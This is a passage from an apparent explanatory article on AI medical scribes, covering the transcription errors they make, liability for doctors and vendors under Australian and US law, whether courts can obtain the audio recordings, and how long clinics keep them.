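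Other mistakes would not look odd to a colleague reading the note. Sean Stevens, a GP in Perth who advises a scribe company, told Cockburn that scribes sometimes write "right" when the doctor said "left". Digital Rights Watch found a case in which a scribe recorded the wrong breast in a cancer diagnosis. Stevens said he now corrects about one in every three or four transcriptions, whereas three years ago he made several corrections in each. His experience suggests that the products have improved, but also that a doctor who stops checking will soon sign a note that contains an error.

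Australian law gives doctors a defence if they acted in line with widely accepted professional practice, according to Maurice Blackburn, a law firm that represents injured patients. A doctor who reviewed the draft but missed a subtle mistake could try to use this defence, though it would be harder to use after signing a draft unread, since regulators and insurers tell doctors to check them. An unedited note alone would not prove that the doctor had failed to check it.

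The vendor's liability is less clear. An injured patient could argue that the software was defective, while the vendor could reply that it sold a drafting tool and told clinicians to review the output. Maurice Blackburn says liability will depend on the circumstances. The contract may also decide who ends up paying. *Is AI A OK*, a 2025 article on the legal risks for Australian GPs, discusses terms that shift liability away from the vendor. Such terms can leave a practice paying for a software error, but they do not usually remove the patient's right to sue.

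### Whether a court can demand the audio

In American lawsuits, each side can demand relevant documents and recordings from the other through a process called discovery. The AMA's article says that recordings and other aids to writing the chart should be protected from discovery. The ruling in Raphael's case does not establish that protection, because it concerns a patient's request under the medical records law, which deals with discovery in a separate section. So a patient who sues for malpractice could still seek a recording that a clinic had refused to give her.

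The more common obstacle will be that the recording has been deleted. Patients usually have at least a year to sue, and often longer, but vendors may delete audio after 30 days. Courts do not normally penalise a clinic for routine deletion before it had reason to expect a lawsuit. Once it can reasonably expect one, it generally has to preserve relevant evidence, and a judge may impose penalties if it doesn't. A letter on day 20 that mentions an injury and a possible claim would therefore be more likely to stop deletion than an ordinary request to amend the note.

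Doctors can benefit from recordings too. Suppose Dr Lind told Mrs Hale to come back at once if she coughed up blood, but the scribe left the warning out and the note was signed without it. If Mrs Hale then coughed up blood, waited a week and later sued, the audio would show that Dr Lind had warned her. Maurice Blackburn also expects transcripts to help either side, depending on what was said.

A recording cannot settle every dispute. It could show that nobody discussed Mrs Hale's throat, but not that Dr Lind never looked at it. Maurice Blackburn gives the example of a normally active child who sits motionless on their mother's lap, which an audio recording would not capture.

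Indemnity insurers do not appear to have agreed on how long doctors should keep the audio. McDonald's advice concerns the review of notes, which reduces errors but does not help a doctor prove later what happened. Keeping recordings longer would preserve evidence for both sides but also increase the damage from a data breach. A clinic should apply its chosen retention period consistently, because deleting one recording early after a complaint would look like an attempt to hide something.
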